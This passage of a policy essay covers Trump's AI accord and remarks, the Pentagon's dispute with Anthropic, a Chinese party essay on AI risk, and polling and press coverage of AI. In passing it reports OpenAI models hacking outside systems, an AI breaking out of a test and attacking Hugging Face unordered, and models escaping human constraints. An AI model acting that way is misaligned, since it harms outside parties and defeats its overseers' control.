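Trump endorsed the version Karpf had warned about twelve days earlier, praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance stressed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which makes any promise by OpenAI to police itself less credible.

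Trump also signed an order that day telling the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". In federal documents the term may now refer to a program that sorts benefit claims, so its use there is not evidence that superintelligence has arrived.

During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A few days later, however, Trump turned down calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. A hotline can stop a misunderstanding from growing into a crisis, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

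On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Its head was Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which suggests that Trump saw AI partly as a matter of national security. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

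Trump's tone had changed much more than his policy since the "hoax" posts, because guardrails that aren't robust regulation are presumably voluntary, like the accord. Taken alone, the September posts suggest that the government had ignored the warnings, while the remark about guardrails suggests that it had accepted them. The government's requirements for developers are better evidence than either, and neither the accord nor Trump's November remarks imposed any.

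In November, Amodei (2026) asked for considerably more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit is the most interesting because, on Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, recursive self-improvement is at the centre of the company's business plan. Asking for a legal limit on it goes against Anthropic's interests more than asking for evaluators, whom the company already admits. Amodei still considered stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

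### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was already in the courts when Amodei published his September essay. It began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to sabotage or spying.

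Federal courts reached different conclusions about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

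The majority is understandably concerned about relying on a model whose developer decides during training what it will refuse to do, and may change that in the next version. An officer who uses the model has to trust that it won't refuse an order at a bad moment because someone at the developer disapproves. Rifles don't raise this concern because the company that sells them can't change what they do after the army has bought them.

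But this influence also makes a model safe, if anything does. In his November essay, Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, and on whether the developer will hold it back "when something looks wrong". He was describing safeguards, but the majority saw much the same power as a threat. A military customer can reasonably want a model that no private company can alter from outside, but it should worry much more about a model that nobody can correct.

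Some people see the dispute as a natural result of how Anthropic talks. Amodei wrote in January that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that the United States should keep its controls on exports to China. They argue that if AI will determine which countries are powerful, no government can let a private company choose how its army uses it, because voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. In their view, a company that describes its product this way should expect the state to want control of it.

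This is a serious argument about who should make decisions, and the people who believe most strongly in AI's power should find it hardest to dismiss. But it doesn't show that the government chose a lawful or sensible way to act on it. Congress could have passed a law about military AI, or the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses, not to have a general veto over military policy, and suppliers often negotiate conditions of use.

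The opposing view is that the dispute was about contract terms and speech, and had little to do with grand claims about AI. The California ruling supports the point about speech, and a comparison with xAI supports the point about terms. Musk's claims about AI are at least as dramatic as Amodei's, and his influence on Grok 4 was fairly direct, since the model sometimes looked up his opinions before answering. Yet Musk later made a deal for the military to run Grok on classified systems. If dramatic claims or an owner's influence had been enough to bring on a designation, xAI should have been an obvious candidate. Unlike xAI, Anthropic asked for limits that the government would not accept.

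The comparison covers only two companies, and they differ in other ways, including their politics. The government might also have cared less about the two refused uses if it had thought Claude was ordinary office software. So the rhetoric may have made the dispute more serious without causing it.

Amodei's statements about AI's power are documented, as are the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, the government's refusal, and the reported grounds for the rulings. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for something it said, but this doesn't show that the government was reacting to forecasts about superintelligence. Commentators have only inferred that the Pentagon sought control because Anthropic had called AI so powerful. Pentagon emails or testimony citing the company's forecasts would be evidence for that inference.

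Trump came closest to making the connection in his posts. On 14 September, while calling the danger a hoax, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, but he didn't say what they were. ABC News mentions the Pentagon's designation and a temporary government ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models as background. It is hard to see why a company would need stopping if its technology posed no danger, unless he distrusted the company more than the technology.

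### Warnings in China's official press

On 14 September, Trump claimed that Xi had just promised not to hold AI back in China. Stan notes that Trump didn't say where Xi had made the promise. Two months later, China's official press was publishing warnings similar to Amodei's.

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", or runaway recursive self-improvement, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). On 3 November, China's economic planning agency had already said that the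 country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

The essay isn't independent evidence that the models are dangerous, since its writers could have read the same American reports as everyone else. But it bears on Trump's argument that only China gains from American caution. If Chinese leaders fear the same dangers, they have a reason to want a slowdown that includes their own companies, which makes Amodei's third step look less hopeless.

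The Chinese warning can also be read more suspiciously. In the United States, the companies issued the warnings and asked a reluctant government to act. In China, the warning came from the ruling party, which already has great power over its companies and can cite the warning to justify using more of it. Publishing a warning in a journal also commits the party to very little, and Beijing would be happy to see American labs slow down while Chinese ones caught up. Chinese rules that visibly delayed a Chinese model would be hard to explain this way.

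## What the claims do to public opinion

Some critics argue that talk of future superintelligence draws voters' attention away from the harm AI does now. This argument is often called the distraction thesis.

### The distraction thesis

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risk in public debate, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

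The thesis depends on attention being limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a committee that spends a week on superintelligence has a week less for biased hiring software. AI companies may also prefer to talk about the distant threat. A commentary in The Wire Science suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat takes "far less sacrifice" than dealing with harm the companies' products already cause. A developer can warn about superintelligence without changing its products, but it has to change its image generator to stop it from making fake nude pictures.

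Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette companies met because they feared that scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies' talk of future catastrophe serves the same purpose.

Some proponents call such risks "wishful worries". *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) takes the phrase from Brock, who in 2019 defined wishful worries as "problems that it would be nice to have". For example, an executive who worries about how people will spend their time once machines do all the work is assuming that machines will be able to do it. Hanna told KQED that asking for someone's p(doom) was "asking the wrong question" when people were already using AI to make fake pornography, choose military targets and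 judge students' exams.

Calling a concern a "wishful worry" explains why someone might enjoy it, but doesn't show whether the problem will occur. Until July 2026, the idea that an AI system would break out of a test and attack another company could have been called a wishful worry.

The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the opposing view, that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. Senator Sanders fits this view, since by September 2026 he had proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. But the White House promises that O'Shaughnessy criticised in 2023 fit the distraction thesis, because they largely left out products already on sale.

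### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe from AI make people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

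One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

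The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
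| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase of 0.28 is 7 percent of the scale's range. If warnings also distracted people, the other three rows should show decreases, but five of the six results are increases.

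The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for multiple testing, the May result had a p-value of 0.051, just above the threshold. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it, so it was probably chance, but it makes the paper's title sound a little too confident. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks did "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

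The ratings also made it easy for participants to say they were worried about everything. Someone can give both extinction and biased software a nine out of ten, but an editor who runs one story has to leave out another. If a newspaper has room for ten AI stories a week and gives four to superintelligence, its readers may say they are as worried about biased software as ever, but they will hear about fewer cases of it.

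A survey experiment can't detect that kind of distraction or show how legislators spend their time. To do that, researchers would have to count news stories and committee hearings over several years. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines in a single sitting, on people who had probably been hearing about AI and extinction for a year.

### Whether people believe warnings from AI companies

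Hoes and Gilardi compared different messages without varying who delivered them. No published experiment appears to show whether people believe a warning about AI more or less when it comes from an AI company.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment designed to test whether the source of a message about AI risk affects how credible people find it. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults looked at a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds and rated its credibility. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments. The public record contains the design and raw data but no results. With only about 106 people for each source, the experiment could miss a modest difference between sources.

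Focus groups in the United States provide limited evidence of how these claims affect public opinion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to a script about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the attack on Hugging Face, and Engagious says this description had "a sizable persuasive effect".

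This suggests that an actual incident persuades people better than an executive's authority does. But Engagious gives no sample size or percentages, and it made other changes to the script between the rounds that might also have helped. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction.

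Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Other message tests also suggest that warnings of extinction are a poor way to persuade people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent must both distrust the executives and share the concern that many executives express. Some may be worried because they distrust the executives,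 since a dangerous technology is more frightening when the people in charge of it seem reckless.

### What polls found in 2026

The table compares recent and earlier answers to the same questions. The figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), the trends Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Quoted words are the pollsters' own.

| Pollster | Question | Answer | Earlier | 2026 |
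| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" | More concerned than excited | 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether AI will do "more good than harm" in "your day-to-day life", or the reverse | More harm | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not" | Not enough | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March) |
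| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether those leading AI development "represent your interests" | They do not | 37% (April 2025) | 47% (March) |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm than good | More harm | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Gallup | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | "A lot" or "some" | 31% (2025) | 27% |

Whether worry about AI is rising depends on the starting year. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found a clear increase since 2025 in the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good. Pew and Gallup found almost no change since 2023.

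The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Quinnipiac offers no middle option, which probably explains much of the gap between its 53 percent and Gallup's 39.

Support for regulation is high in every poll. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and that 12 percent wanted less. Quinnipiac found in September that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

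Americans also seem to hold several worries about AI at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a September poll in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

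Worry about extinction looks much weaker when pollsters ask how likely it is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, but a person can reasonably be concerned about something unlikely. The polls were also almost four months apart and covered different groups.

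Talk of extinction had hardly displaced other issues for the voters in Jain's poll. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely left AI out of theirs. They may think extinction is far off or that nobody can prevent it. Some may also not have meant their answer very seriously, since it is easy to tell a pollster that humanity will probably die out.

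### Why a trend cannot show what caused it

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. Between those surveys, AI executives signed the statement on extinction and Altman testified to the Senate. But ChatGPT also reached 100 million users by February 2023, so many people could see for themselves what AI did. It's impossible to tell from the two surveys how much each of these developments contributed to the rise.

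The executives' claims have become more dramatic since 2023, while the overall level of public concern about AI in Pew's surveys has barely changed. This is some evidence that the claims don't drive public concern, but concern has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, while it fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

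Worry about jobs may explain part of the rise among the young. In 2026, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. That worry may come from seeing fewer employers hiring, or from a developer's forecast, such as Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey that interviewed the same 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July, so a change in the results can't come from having reached different people. Between the two rounds, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release. There was no statistically significant change in the share of all respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country (42 percent before, 39 percent after) or in the share who thought the government had done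 too little to regulate AI (65 percent before, 68 percent after).

Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points over the same period, so opinions about AI can change within a few months. But the Mythos announcement may still have had a small effect, because the survey's margin of error allows for a rise of about two points in the share expecting harm. Other news may also have offset an effect, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the announcement.

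The causes were even harder to separate in September, because the Hugging Face attack had already "rattled" Washington, according to Axios, when Coxon issued his warning. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". If a poll had shown a ten-point jump in concern that week, nobody could have said how much was due to the warning and how much to the attack.

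Politicians' responses may also affect opinion, but most of the partisan gap in concern about AI was probably there before Trump's "hoax" posts. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found, in a poll taken days after the posts, that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll had already found 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans very concerned about AI, though the two polls asked different questions.

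A pollster could learn more by showing all respondents the same warning, attributed to an executive for a random half and to a university scientist for the rest. Any difference in their answers beyond chance would come from the attribution. The experiment would show which source people believe more, but not how much years of such warnings had already changed their minds.

### How the press reports predictions

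Most people learn of an executive's prediction from the news. A headline such as "Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years" is accurate as long as Musk said it, so a journalist can publish it without finding out anything about AI. Such stories take little work to produce and never need a correction, even if the prediction fails. They would be much more useful with a sentence about the speaker's record, which in this case could mention that Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 had failed.

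Bareis studied how companies, technology leaders and journalists created excitement about chatbots between November 2022 and August 2024. He examined the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent figures and articles in *The New York Times*. He found four recurring elements: presenting language models as sources of knowledge, dwelling on chatbots' eerie behaviour, describing competition between companies as a battle, and predicting either apocalypse or a kind of salvation. In his account, promoters need an audience, and journalists and social media users help create the hype by passing on the promoters' claims.

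This is a plausible description of the coverage, but it doesn't measure how common each element was or how it affected readers. Bareis also defines hype as promoting something "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Under that definition, calling a claim hype requires showing that it is implausible, which can't be done from the way newspapers report it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a separate study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often discusses existential risk.

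Critics disagree about what the press neglects. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* accuses newspapers of concentrating on doom and playing down realistic criticism to protect their access to powerful companies. Its main example is a *New York Times* article that, it says, took 38 paragraphs to give any reasons for the public's hostility to AI. This is poor evidence about the press in general because it is only one article and a reader disputed the description, replying that earlier paragraphs had covered copyright lawsuits, fears of a financial bubble and AI features that nobody had asked for.

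Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to face what the Hugging Face attack implied. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Most participants in Engagious's August groups hadn't heard of the attack before their session, and many were horrified when they learned of it.

The wording of a story can also hide who was responsible. Bender told KQED that people often describe AI systems as acting by themselves, which leaves out the people who built and used them. Quinnipiac's announcement of its September poll, for instance, mentions "rogue AI agents", a phrase that omits what OpenAI had done to make the Hugging Face attack possible. But a story that mentioned only OpenAI's decisions would leave out that nobody had ordered the attack, which is what made it news.
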